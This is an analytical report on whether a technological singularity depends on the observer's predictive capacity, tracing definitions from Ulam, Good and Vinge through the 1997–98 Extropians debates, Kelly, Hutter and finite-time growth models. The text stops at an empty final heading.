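# Whether a technological singularity can be defined independently of the observer's reasoning capacity

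## What is meant by a technological singularity and by an observer

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition, driven by machine intelligence, that would mark a break in human history. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x has no value at x = 0. Authors disagree about how to define the technological version. Some define it by the speed of growth, some by the arrival of machines with superhuman ability, and some as the point past which people can no longer foresee what will happen.

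Defining a technological singularity as the point at which prediction fails implicitly refers to a predictor. A more capable predictor might see further ahead, so the singularity would come later for that predictor, or not at all. It is therefore unclear whether such a singularity is a fact about the world, about the predictor, or about the relation between the two.

### Altman's two statements

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his blog essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In July 2026 he told a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). On another podcast, released on December 6, he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, 2026). Taken literally, the two podcast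 remarks mean that the singularity had begun by July but had not yet begun in December.

Altman may have been speaking loosely, or he may have changed his mind. Either way, it is unclear what evidence would show which statement was right.

The journalists who covered the July remark interpreted "singularity" differently. Max Zahn of ABC News took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself, which one could check by measuring how much of the work of building new models is done by existing ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described the threshold as AI that surpasses humans, which one would check by comparing their abilities. Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity' era*, described it as the point when AI's development could become difficult for humans to "understand, predict or control", which one would check partly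 by looking at how accurate people's forecasts have been. A company could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, wrote of the December remark that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, complained that none of the executives who announce the singularity had defined it. He considered several definitions in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* and concluded that AI met none of them. He argued that humans have not lost control of AI because they can still switch the systems off. To assess superhuman ability, he listed ten tasks that a machine as good as the best human experts should manage, and counted at most two that current AI could do. For the definition that people can no longer see into the future,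 he wrote only that he did not think the moment had come, and pointed to an entrepreneur's post on X. His brief treatment is understandable, because it is hard to test for lost foresight without first deciding whose foresight counts.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

A different definition came before the prediction-based one. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. In Ulam's account, this progress had the "appearance" of leading toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam was paraphrasing, so the wording may be as much his as von Neumann's. In this version, the singularity is the end of a way of life. It involves neither superhuman machines nor a failure of forecasting, although the word "appearance"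 suggests an observer.

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced machines into the discussion in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His definition compares the intellectual abilities of machines and people, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone can foresee the explosion.

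Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, brought these ideas together in a talk at a NASA symposium, quoting both Ulam and Good (Vinge, 1993, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*). He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also reported that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. He wrote that, "from the human point of view", the coming change would throw away all previous rules.

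Vinge describes the essence of the Singularity in two ways, and neither is the wall, though many people have taken the wall as his definition. He first calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", and later says the essence is the "intellectual runaway", which is closer to Good's explosion. He presents the wall as something that writers felt, an early symptom of what was coming. Vinge evidently expected superhuman machines, runaway progress and a failure of foresight to come together, and if they do, there is no need to specify which of them the word means.

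### Why the definitions conflict

By 2007 the meanings of "singularity" had diverged enough that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into schools. Yudkowsky (2007) gave each school a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive |
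| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the resulting future will be stranger than most science fiction | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than humans can make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits |

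The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. This forecast contradicts the event horizon school, which holds that humans cannot predict what smarter minds will do. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion school, which expects progress to speed up once machines do the research, so the old curve would no longer apply. These two schools also contradict each other, because the claim that superhuman minds will improve themselves until they reach physical limits is itself a prediction about what they will do.

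Two of the three strong claims are thus partly about forecasters. Accelerating change implies that people can work out when a new technology will arrive, while the event horizon implies that the later future is unpredictable to them. The strong version of the intelligence explosion is not about what anybody can foresee. Yudkowsky assigns Vinge to the event horizon school and calls it the original meaning of the term. That reading fits Vinge's image of an opaque wall better than his remarks about the essence of the singularity.

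The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar division in a 1998 comment on Vinge. He distinguished Verticality, the claim that technological development becomes extremely fast; Superintelligence, the claim that somebody creates superhuman artificial intelligence; and Unpredictability, the claim that past a certain point people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Unpredictability is a stronger claim than that people do not know what will happen, because it means they could not find out.

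To Bostrom, Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but it was not clear which of them were part of the definition. Suppose progress becomes extremely fast and superhuman AI arrives, but people can still predict a good deal about what comes next. We could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its being unpredictable. Bostrom called the choice between these descriptions a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people do not misunderstand each other.

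He was right that no discovery could answer it, but the choice determines which discoveries matter afterwards. Anyone who chooses Verticality can measure growth, and anyone who chooses Superintelligence can compare machines with people. Anyone who chooses Unpredictability must also decide who is supposed to be doing the predicting.

### Who the observer is

In this report, an observer is any person, group or machine that tries to predict or understand events using the data, time and reasoning ability it has. All three affect how far ahead the observer can predict. Someone who looks out of the window can usefully predict the weather for the next few hours. A weather service with satellites and supercomputers can do so for a week or more, after which its forecasts gradually become no better than the average for the season. An observer's prediction horizon is the point past which its predictions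 are no better than uninformed guesses.

"The human point of view" therefore covers many different observers. Vinge partly acknowledged this when he wrote that the event that triggers the singularity would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", which implies that researchers normally see further than the public. Altman acknowledged it more directly in December. He wants a limit on how far AI may exceed people so that, as Sanders quotes him, "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He doubts that the limit has to last forever, "because I think people will get smarter". By that reasoning, the horizon moves when the observers improve, even if the machines stay the same.

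A horizon also depends on the question. According to a post by the podcast's hosts, which Stanciuc reproduced, Altman expected the next models to help invent anything from new chips to space elevators. He said that the order of the inventions would probably be very unpredictable, while "the trend seems certain". If he is right, the same person at the same moment can predict much further ahead on some questions than on others. A claim that the future is unpredictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a predictor and a question.

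### Predicting, explaining and comprehending

Popular definitions tend to group several kinds of failure together, and Mullick's "understand, predict or control" is typical. To predict an event is to say beforehand that it will happen, more reliably than by guessing. To explain it is to say why it happened. To comprehend it is to hold the explanation in mind well enough to use it, for instance to answer a new question about the same subject without help.

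People often have one of these without the others. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from records of earlier ones, with no physical account of why the Moon goes dark. Seismologists can explain an earthquake by the slip of a fault but cannot predict the day it will happen. Mathematics has cases of explanation without full comprehension. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through well over a thousand cases. A student can learn why the proof's strategy works, but nobody can keep all the cases in their head.

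A singularity defined by failed prediction and one defined by failed comprehension could have different dates. AI systems might make discoveries nobody foresaw and then teach them so well that any interested adult could follow, in which case only prediction would have failed. Or economists might accurately forecast the growth of output from a curve while no human understands any of the inventions behind it.

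Control is distinct from both prediction and understanding, since astronomers can predict eclipses that they cannot prevent, and most drivers control engines that they could not explain. Altman said that things people cannot understand "may also be harder for us to control", which is a reasonable conjecture. A definition that lists understanding and control together makes it harder to see that the connection between them needs evidence.

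### Three ways of depending on an observer

The complaint that a definition "depends on the observer" can mean at least three things, and they are easy to confuse.

A definition may mention an observer without making what it covers depend on who is observing. Ultrasound, for example, is sound too high for humans to hear, above about 20 kilohertz. The sound of a dog whistle in that range is ultrasound even though dogs can hear it, and a deaf engineer could establish this with a microphone.

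Or the answer may change with the observer. The sea horizon is about five kilometers away for a bather whose eyes are two meters above the water, and about twenty for a lookout thirty meters up a mast. A buoy ten kilometers from both of them is therefore over the horizon for the bather but not for the lookout. They do not disagree, because "over the horizon" depends on the observer's position, which the phrase leaves unspecified. The definition of ultrasound, by contrast, already specifies the observer.

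Finally, somebody's judgment may make the answer true. The winning jam at a village fair is whichever one the judge picks. Visitors may think the judge chose badly, but they cannot discover that a different jar really won.

Only the jam example depends on someone's judgment. The whistle would still give off ultrasound if every reference book listed it wrongly. A bather who is too low in the water to see the buoy may mistake a wave for it and swear to have seen it, but still cannot see it. An answer can therefore mention an observer, and vary from one observer to the next, without being a matter of opinion.

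Prediction is a slightly harder case because the observer's mind is part of the subject. Philosophers call a fact mind-independent if it holds whatever anyone thinks, knows or is able to work out. "This analyst cannot forecast next year's AI models better than chance" does not meet that standard, because its truth depends on what the analyst is able to work out. But the analyst's opinion does not settle whether it is true, much as people's opinions of their own eyesight do not settle how well they see. Anyone can test the claim by collecting the analyst's forecasts and scoring them a year later, and an overconfident analyst may be well past the horizon without suspecting it.

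Predictions can also change what they predict. Depositors who expect a bank to fail may withdraw their money and bring it down. Their judgment is then a cause of the failure. But unlike a jam's win in a contest, which consists in a judge's decision, the failure consists in the bank being unable to pay, and it would be just as real if nobody had expected it.

In 2026, Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole (The Week, *Have we reached the AI singularity?*). Someone falling in crosses the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, while "everything still seems the same as before". If the comparison holds, people could enter the singularity without noticing, so how things seem to them would be poor evidence of whether it has happened.

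The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a similar warning in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He points out that exponential growth looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on the curve, because an exponential quantity multiplies by the same factor over any ten years. Every generation on the curve can therefore feel that it is standing at the foot of a cliff, so the feeling is not evidence that one date is special. Altman had made the same observation in his 2025 essay to reassure readers that living through the singularity would feel manageable.

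Some tests of machine intelligence depend on human judgment. Seth says that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, measures what it takes for a person to decide that an AI is intelligent, and that this keeps changing. A singularity defined by that sort of verdict would depend on who was judging. Most definitions don't rely on such a verdict, and they fall into three main groups. In the first, which people were already debating in 1997, the singularity is a prediction horizon, so every observer has their own and it makes no sense to ask when it happens without saying for whom. In the second, the singularity is a change in the world, such as runaway growth or the arrival of superhuman machines, and whether it happens doesn't depend on how well anyone foresees it. In the third, the singularity is the failure of prediction for a reference observer,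 meaning a stated class of reasoners with stated data, time and tools. Once the definition names that observer, everyone who asks should get the same answer.

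## The view that the singularity is relative to whoever is predicting

### The exchange of September 1997

The claim that the singularity depends on the observer goes back at least to a short exchange in August 1997 on the Extropians email list, an early forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Members were discussing "black goo", a hypothetical swarm of self-copying microscopic machines released to destroy the world. John K. Clark thought the goo would be harmless after the singularity, because technology would advance so fast that the goo would look primitive within hours. Dan Clemmensen (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, replied that the danger would come before the singularity, since the goo could copy itself in hours while human designers would need days or years to invent a defense. He therefore wanted people to bring about the singularity first. He defined the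 singularity, crediting Vinge, as "the point in the future past which prediction becomes meaningless".

Bostrom (1997) replied the next day, September 1, that Clemmensen's definition makes the singularity "observer-moment relative", because whether there is one depends on who is predicting and when. If Bostrom could say anything meaningful in advance about what would become of intelligence, there would be no singularity for him, even if change accelerated immensely and computing power exploded. He thought "singularity" was a better name for those events, whether or not anyone could predict where they would lead. He proposed calling what Clemmensen had defined "the horizon".

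Bostrom's message is only a paragraph long and leaves some steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. By Clemmensen's definition, the singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless.
2. How far ahead anyone can make meaningful predictions depends on who they are and when they try.
3. Therefore the same future can contain a singularity for one observer at one moment and none for another.
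4. Accelerating change, feedback loops and growth in computing power would be the same whoever was predicting.
5. Therefore all of those events could happen without a singularity for a given observer.
6. It is more useful for the word "singularity" to refer to the events, so the point where prediction fails needs another name.

The second step is easy to accept when observers have different data or different amounts of time, but it also holds when they differ only in reasoning. Suppose two people who both know what a prime number is each get ten seconds to look at the numbers 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and only one of them recognizes the primes. That person can continue the list indefinitely, while the other has to guess.

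For Bostrom, a single meaningful prediction was enough to rule out the singularity, and Clemmensen's own message may well have contained one. He predicted that growth after the singularity would soon run into the limits set by physics, and that present ideas of art and freedom would lose their meaning. If either prediction was meaningful, then by Bostrom's standard there was no singularity for him. He could have replied that he meant detailed predictions. That stricter standard would bring everyone's horizon closer, but the horizon would still differ from person to person.

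Clemmensen could also have said that prediction becomes meaningless for anyone, however capable. That would have removed the relativity, but he would have needed to show that some limit applies to every possible predictor. He did neither. In October, in *Re: Singularity*, Clemmensen (1997) still described a point beyond which prediction is impossible, and he now named the development of superintelligence as its cause. He admitted that "singularity" was only a loose analogy and suggested supercooled water as a better one. Such water is still liquid below its freezing point, and a slight disturbance turns it to ice at once. It freezes whether or not anyone predicted it, so the analogy fits Bostrom's use of "singularity" better than Clemmensen's.

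The horizon may not have a sharp edge either. That same month Ramez Naam, another member of the list, called it more of an "event fog", in which the ability to predict fades with distance. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Constraints on the "singularity"*, replied that after a few rounds of self-improvement a superintelligence would be so deep in the fog that the gradient would be irrelevant. Both could be right, but if foresight fades gradually, the date of anyone's horizon depends partly on how poor a prediction they will accept.

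### The commentators of 1998

The following year the economist Robin Hanson organized a debate about Vinge's idea. He recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge then replied, and members of the Extropians list discussed the results for two weeks.

Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen, noted that every prediction has an observer, who estimates particular quantities for a certain time ahead. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "Singularity" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry, and "an ever-elusive position". He also argued, as Bostrom had not, that if the singularity is the point where people can no longer predict how civilization will develop, then "for most people, this Singularity point has already arrived", because most people have never tried to understand the trends. More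 and smarter machines would leave them about as confused as before. Meanwhile, he thought, research organizations might build increasingly accurate models of the whole system. On this view, an institution's horizon could keep receding after the public had passed its own.

Damien Sullivan's contribution grew out of an earlier post, *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky* (Sullivan, 1996), in which he rejected the idea that superhuman minds would have thoughts that humans could never understand. He argued that people can act as universal Turing machines, meaning they can carry out any step-by-step computation with enough time and memory. A superhuman mind would then differ from a human one as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. An open-minded person could understand anything it could do, "given time and data".

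In the 1998 discussion, Sullivan added that beings who thought a thousand times faster than humans might still overwhelm humanity in practice, but he suspected that this was "largely a matter of perspective". In his view, progress bewilders people who are not taking part in it, as when isolated hunter-gatherers meet an industrial society. He saw no reason why people at the cutting edge should lose track of changes they were making themselves.

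Because Sullivan includes the qualification "given time and data," his argument rules out only a horizon that no amount of time or data could move. It still allows a practical horizon that differs from person to person. Someone who would need a century to understand next year's machine cannot predict what it will do next year, even if it is fully comprehensible in principle.

Michael Lorrey (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, went furthest, describing the singularity as the horizon of anybody's vision of the future. As people approached it, they would become more intelligent and see further, so it would "NEVER be reached". He also thought that the list's internet culture was already past the horizon of some people then living. In the same thread, den Otter (1998) objected that if the singularity begins when superintelligence emerges, it is a real event at a fixed time, perhaps thirty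 years away.

Whether anyone reaches their horizon depends on how fast their foresight shrinks. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) discusses this in an exchange between More, a philosopher who was also one of Hanson's commentators, and Kurzweil, an inventor. More distinguished a prediction horizon fixed at a particular date from one that moves. As progress accelerates, he said, people see fewer years ahead, but the horizon still moves to later dates.

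Both can be true. Suppose a forecaster can see twenty years ahead in 2030, to 2050, but only fifteen years ahead in 2040, to 2055. The distance has shrunk by five years, yet the horizon has moved five years later. If the distance had shrunk to ten years instead, the horizon would still be 2050. If a forecaster loses a year of foresight every year, the horizon stays at the same date and the forecaster eventually reaches it. Lorrey's "never" assumes that foresight shrinks by less than a year per year.

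Kurzweil thought that someone would always be able to keep up with the changes. He said that changes people cannot follow today might be comprehensible when they occur, though that "someone" may be a superintelligence.

### Kelly's argument that the singularity is always near

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, examined Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his website, The Technium. The chart shows major events in history arriving at shorter and shorter intervals, and it stops about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present day, the singularity appeared to be happening right then. Kelly argued that somebody who drew the chart in 1800, or when radio was new, would also have thought the singularity was happening in their own time.

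Kelly concluded that the singularity is a "traveling mirage" that moves along with the people looking for it. He explained that an exponential curve looks vertical near the right-hand edge of any graph, but if one adds another ten years and redraws the graph to fit, that section flattens out and a new steep section appears at the new edge. Seth and Altman later gave the same explanation for how exponential growth feels from any point along it.

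This is a good reason not to read a date off the steep part of an exponential curve. It has less force against Clemmensen's definition, because a curve can look steep and still be easy to predict, and few curves are easier to extrapolate than an exponential one. Kelly also limits his claim to exponential growth, and some other kinds of growth do reach infinity at a definite date. The only thing about the observer that matters in his argument is when they live, so everyone in 1800 would have seen the steep part in the same place, however intelligent they were.

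Kelly also argues that people cannot perceive such a transition while they are inside it. He imagines cavemen around a campfire, one of whom announces that they are all talking, while the others have no idea what he means. The change from grunts to language was so gradual that nobody could have noticed it at the time, and only people who already had language could look back and see that something had changed. Kelly's observers are inside the singularity and unaware of it, unlike Clemmensen's, who are still before it and cannot see into it. But Kelly says that the coming shift is real. If he is right, people's position affects whether they notice the shift but not whether it happens.

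### Hutter's outsiders and insiders

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) asks more systematically who would notice an intelligence explosion. He divides observers into two groups. Outsiders are ordinary humans who watch at normal speed. Insiders are software minds that live in a virtual world running on increasingly powerful computers.

If machines keep rebuilding a fixed amount of matter into better computers, outsiders at first see the insiders speed up. For a while they can record what happens and play it back in slow motion, though they fall further behind. Eventually their recording equipment can't keep up, and they can measure only coarse physical properties. Hutter compares this to watching a black hole from a safe distance, and he doubts that the outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence. If the computers instead spread outward,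 consuming ever more matter, the outsiders would have to compete with them for resources and would probably not survive to see the outcome.

The insiders could try to explain themselves slowly, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount. An outsider might add artificial parts to their brain to keep up. Hutter expects those parts would do more and more of the thinking until the biological brain was superfluous, at which point the outsider would in effect have become an insider.

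Hutter uses data compression to argue that outsiders would lose track. Insiders would have reason to compress their information, if only to save memory. Compression works by finding patterns and describing them briefly. The phrase "a thousand zeros", for example, is much shorter than the zeros themselves. A message that is as short as possible has no patterns left, since any remaining pattern could be used to shorten it further, so it looks just like random noise. Hutter therefore suggests that a society of increasing intelligence would "maybe" look more and more like noise from the outside.

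The point about compression is correct, but it shows only that the outsiders lack the program that unpacks the data, not that they aren't intelligent enough to understand it. A compressed photograph looks like gibberish in a text editor, but anyone with the right software can view it, and an insider could give the outsiders that software. The argument also applies only to data. If the insiders built a power station, outsiders could still see it and measure how much electricity it produced.

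What insiders would notice depends on how they use the extra computing power. If it speeds up the whole virtual world evenly, including their minds, nothing changes for them, except that the real world seems to slow down if they can observe it. If it is used to run more insiders, no individual becomes more intelligent, although the society as a whole might. If an insider's mind sped up but its surroundings did not, the insider would have more time to think about each thing it saw. Hutter expects that this would lead to better decisions, perhaps up to a limit.

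Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion "might be unobservable", and he asks whether one has really happened if neither group experiences it. He admits that his scenarios are caricatures. They also leave out some simple ways to detect an explosion that nobody feels. For example, insiders could store a copy of an early mind, wake it up later, and give it the same problems as its successors. The comparison would not be entirely straightforward because, as he shows, the size of an improvement depends on the scale used.

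### Two clocks

Hutter also quotes an example, from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, in which outsiders and insiders would disagree, or at least seem to disagree, about whether growth ever becomes infinite. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems that think at human speed take over the research. After two years, they double the speed of the computers they run on. They then do the next two years' work in one year, and the speed doubles again. The next two years' work takes six months, the next takes three, and so on.

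| Doubling | Time it takes on the outsider's clock | Outsider's total | Time it takes on the insider's clock | Insider's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| 10th | about 34 hours | about 3.996 years | 2 years | 20 years |

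After *n* doublings the outsider's clock reads 4 − 4/2ⁿ years. This approaches four as *n* increases, so an infinite number of doublings fits into four years of the outsider's time. The insider's clock reads 2*n* years, which increases without limit. Hutter defines a singularity as infinite change in an observable quantity in finite time. By that definition, a singularity occurs at exactly four years on the outsider's clock but never occurs on the insider's, because for the insider computing speed doubles every two years forever. Real computers could not complete the series, and Hutter expects the laws of physics to stop it.

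The two observers do not really disagree, since either can use the table to work out what the other's clock will read. The difference between their measurements also does not depend on how well either of them reasons. A much more intelligent outsider would still measure four years, and the insiders need to be fast but not especially clever. In a post to the Extropians list, Vinge said that human minds copied into faster and faster computers would be superhuman to the outside world but "would not become much greater within themselves". Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity: Horizon*, made the similar point that a superintelligence no smarter than an ordinary company but a thousand times faster could still produce a year of technological progress every few hours.

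The example therefore shows that a singularity can be relative to a clock, which is a weaker result than showing that it is relative to reasoning capacity. The two are connected because thinking time helps determine how far ahead an observer can predict. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human has almost three years of thinking time to forecast tomorrow's weather, but it has no such advantage when predicting other minds that run at the same speed.

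### The comparison with black holes

In his replies to the 1998 commentators, Vinge said that he had wanted "singularity" to convey, in part, a "prediction horizon". He had in mind the singularities of general relativity, where a simple model fails and one needs a more complicated description, and did not mean that anything would become infinite. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) said that his own metaphor referred to the event horizon around a black hole, which he described as difficult but not impossible to see past.

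Some horizons in relativity depend on the observer. Suppose a rocket accelerates forever at a rate that makes its passengers feel their normal weight. If a flare goes off more than about one light-year behind the rocket as it departs, the light will never catch up, so the passengers have a horizon behind them. Someone coasting without an engine has no such horizon, and if the passengers switch off their engine, the light will eventually reach them.

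A black hole's event horizon is less dependent on the observer. Observers far from the black hole agree about which region light cannot escape from, but what they see at its edge depends on where they are. *A Place at the End of Time*, a short text from Open Book Publishers, explains that outside observers see a falling object freeze at the horizon, while the object itself crosses in a finite time and nothing unusual happens to it. The singularity inside is a future moment that every path within the horizon must reach, regardless of viewpoint. Bostrom's proposal thus fits physicists' usage, in which a horizon may depend on the observer but a singularity does not.

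The analogy fits the details less well because, as Hutter points out, his example reverses the two perspectives. An astronaut who falls into a black hole reaches the singularity in a finite time, but appears to outside observers to take forever even to cross the horizon. In the speed-doubling example, the process takes a finite time for outsiders and forever for insiders.

A more serious difference is that physical horizons block signals. A more intelligent observer sees no further into a black hole, because no light comes out. Clemmensen's horizon can move when an observer thinks harder about data they already have, as the person who spotted the primes did. Horizons in relativity can depend on an observer's position and motion but not on their reasoning capacity, so the comparison cannot show that the singularity depends on reasoning capacity.

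### As many singularities as observers

The main objection to the observer-relative view is that it produces too many singularities. Every observer would have their own, except a good enough predictor, who would have none. An observer's singularity would also shift whenever they learned something or thought of a better method. A few hours before Clemmensen posted his definition, YakWaxx (1997), another member of the list, had asked how anyone could point to a time and say, "that's the singularity". Somebody who accepts Clemmensen's definition can do so only after saying whose singularity they mean, which fits poorly with the way people speak of "the singularity" and give it a date.

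Horizons can differ between predictors and still be real, just as they do between sailors. But the word "singularity" suggests a single event, which is a reason to change the word, and little would be lost by doing so. Instead of saying that the singularity will arrive by 2035, a forecaster could make a clearer claim that people could check, such as that by 2035 economists will no longer be able to predict next year's output better than by guessing.

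The observer-relative view allows for a predictor with no horizon but does not imply that one could exist. If some limits on prediction apply to every reasoner, even the best predictor has a horizon.

Bostrom also had a practical reason for changing the word. He worried that people were using the singularity as an excuse to stop thinking about what came after it, since supposedly nobody could know anything about that. He noted that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had warned against the same habit. People who remember that a horizon depends on the observer are more likely to ask whether a better-informed observer could see further.

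Yudkowsky's solution in 1998 was to call an advance into a faster era of progress a "Horizon" and the total remaking of the world by superintelligences a "Transcendence". He observed that when people ask whether they are already in the Horizon, the answer is usually yes if they compare themselves with the past and no if they think of the future. Whether the Horizon or the Transcendence was the "real" singularity seemed to him a matter of semantics.

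In a message that Hanson (1998) forwarded to the list, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see the singularity "more properly as a horizon", but he kept the term "singularity". He thought "horizon" made the change sound like earlier technological changes, to which people had been flexible enough to adapt, when it would more likely resemble the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He also objected that a horizon recedes only for a traveler who stays the same person on the way. When an embryo becomes a child, for example, the change is so large that he did not find "horizon" an appropriate description, even though one could say that the embryo has simply been enhanced.

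Vinge's objection does not affect Bostrom's argument, which assigns a horizon to each observer at each moment and does not require the observer to remain the same person over time. It matters more to people who are reassured by the idea that they will keep up, as Altman was when he said that people will get smarter. If Hutter is right about what happens to outsiders who add artificial parts to their brains, the minds that keep up may no longer be theirs.

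## The view that the singularity is an event in the world, whoever watches

If "singularity" refers to the upheaval itself, as Bostrom recommended, people can correctly predict a singularity. An economist who correctly predicted that the world's output would be doubling every month by 2045, and described what most of it would consist of, would have predicted the singularity.

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom added that if nobody can know anything about what follows the singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well, because they can't predict the effects of their actions. Defining the singularity by events makes no assumption about how much people can find out about what follows it.

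### Good's loop as a chain reaction

Good's feedback loop is a natural candidate for such an event, because machines carry out every step. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates the loop with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on December 2, 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The reaction dies away if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below one, and grows by itself if *k* is above one.

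Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Each extra layer of uranium raised *k* by making a neutron more likely to hit an atom before escaping. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers, so the team inserted rods that absorb neutrons and then pulled the last one out in stages. Before the final pull, he announced that this time the neutron count would climb without leveling off. With *k* at only 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

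Someone who had stacked the same bricks without knowing what a neutron was would have set off the same reaction, though unlike Fermi they would have been astonished by it. Yudkowsky thinks that whether self-improving AI "goes critical" similarly depends on how much further improvement each improvement in intelligence makes possible. He doesn't expect anyone to work this out with Fermi's precision, because people understand minds much less well than Fermi understood uranium, but their ignorance would not affect whether the AI goes critical.

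### Growth that reaches infinity on a definite date

Some authors define the event more strictly, as growth that would become infinite at a particular time. Let *x* be whatever is growing, and suppose that

dx/dt = a·x^(1+c)

The left side is the speed at which *x* grows. On the right, *a* sets the overall pace and *c* sets the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by *x* gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^c. This rate is constant if *c* is zero, so *x* grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If *c* is above zero, the rate rises as *x* grows.

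To find out when *x* becomes infinite, put everything involving *x* on one side:

x^−(1+c) dx = a dt

Integrating from the starting value x0 at time zero gives

1/x^c = 1/x0^c − a·c·t

The right side falls steadily as time passes. As it approaches zero, *x* has to grow without limit, and it reaches zero at

t* = 1/(a·c·x0^c)

Mathematicians call this finite-time divergence. With x0 = 1, a = 0.05 and c = 1, the divergence comes at 1/0.05, or year 20. Exponential growth that starts at the same 5 percent a year stays finite at every date.

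| Year | Growth with feedback (c = 1) | Exponential growth (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 15 | 4 | 2.12 |
| 19 | 20 | 2.59 |
| 19.9 | 200 | 2.70 |
| 20 | infinite | 2.72 |

The first doubling takes ten years, the next five, and the next two and a half, which is the same pattern as in the speed-doubling example. Weaker feedback only delays the divergence. With c = 0.1, it comes after 200 years instead of 20.

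Kelly's complaint that the singularity is a mirage doesn't apply to this kind of growth. Someone who measures the curve with feedback in year 10 finds that *x* is 2 and calculates that ten years remain. Someone who measures it in year 15 finds that *x* is 4 and calculates that five years remain, so both place the singularity in year 20.

Many people who write about the singularity expect only exponential growth, which, as Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, separates a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. He prefers the strong definition because it removes arguments about what score counts as superhuman.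 A quantity that goes to infinity passes every finite score.

His model shows how the strong singularity could follow the weak one. While humans design AI, its ability grows exponentially. Once AI equals its designers, it takes over the design work, and its growth rate rises with its own ability, as in the equation above with c = 1. As an illustration, he assumes that human intelligence is 100 times that of machines and that machine performance doubles every 18 months. The weak singularity then comes after about ten years and the strong one about two years later. A tenfold error in the assumed gap shifts the date by less than five years. The form of the feedback matters much more, because if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of AI's ability, that ability grows faster than exponentially but remains finite at any given time.

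### The forecast for November 13, 2026

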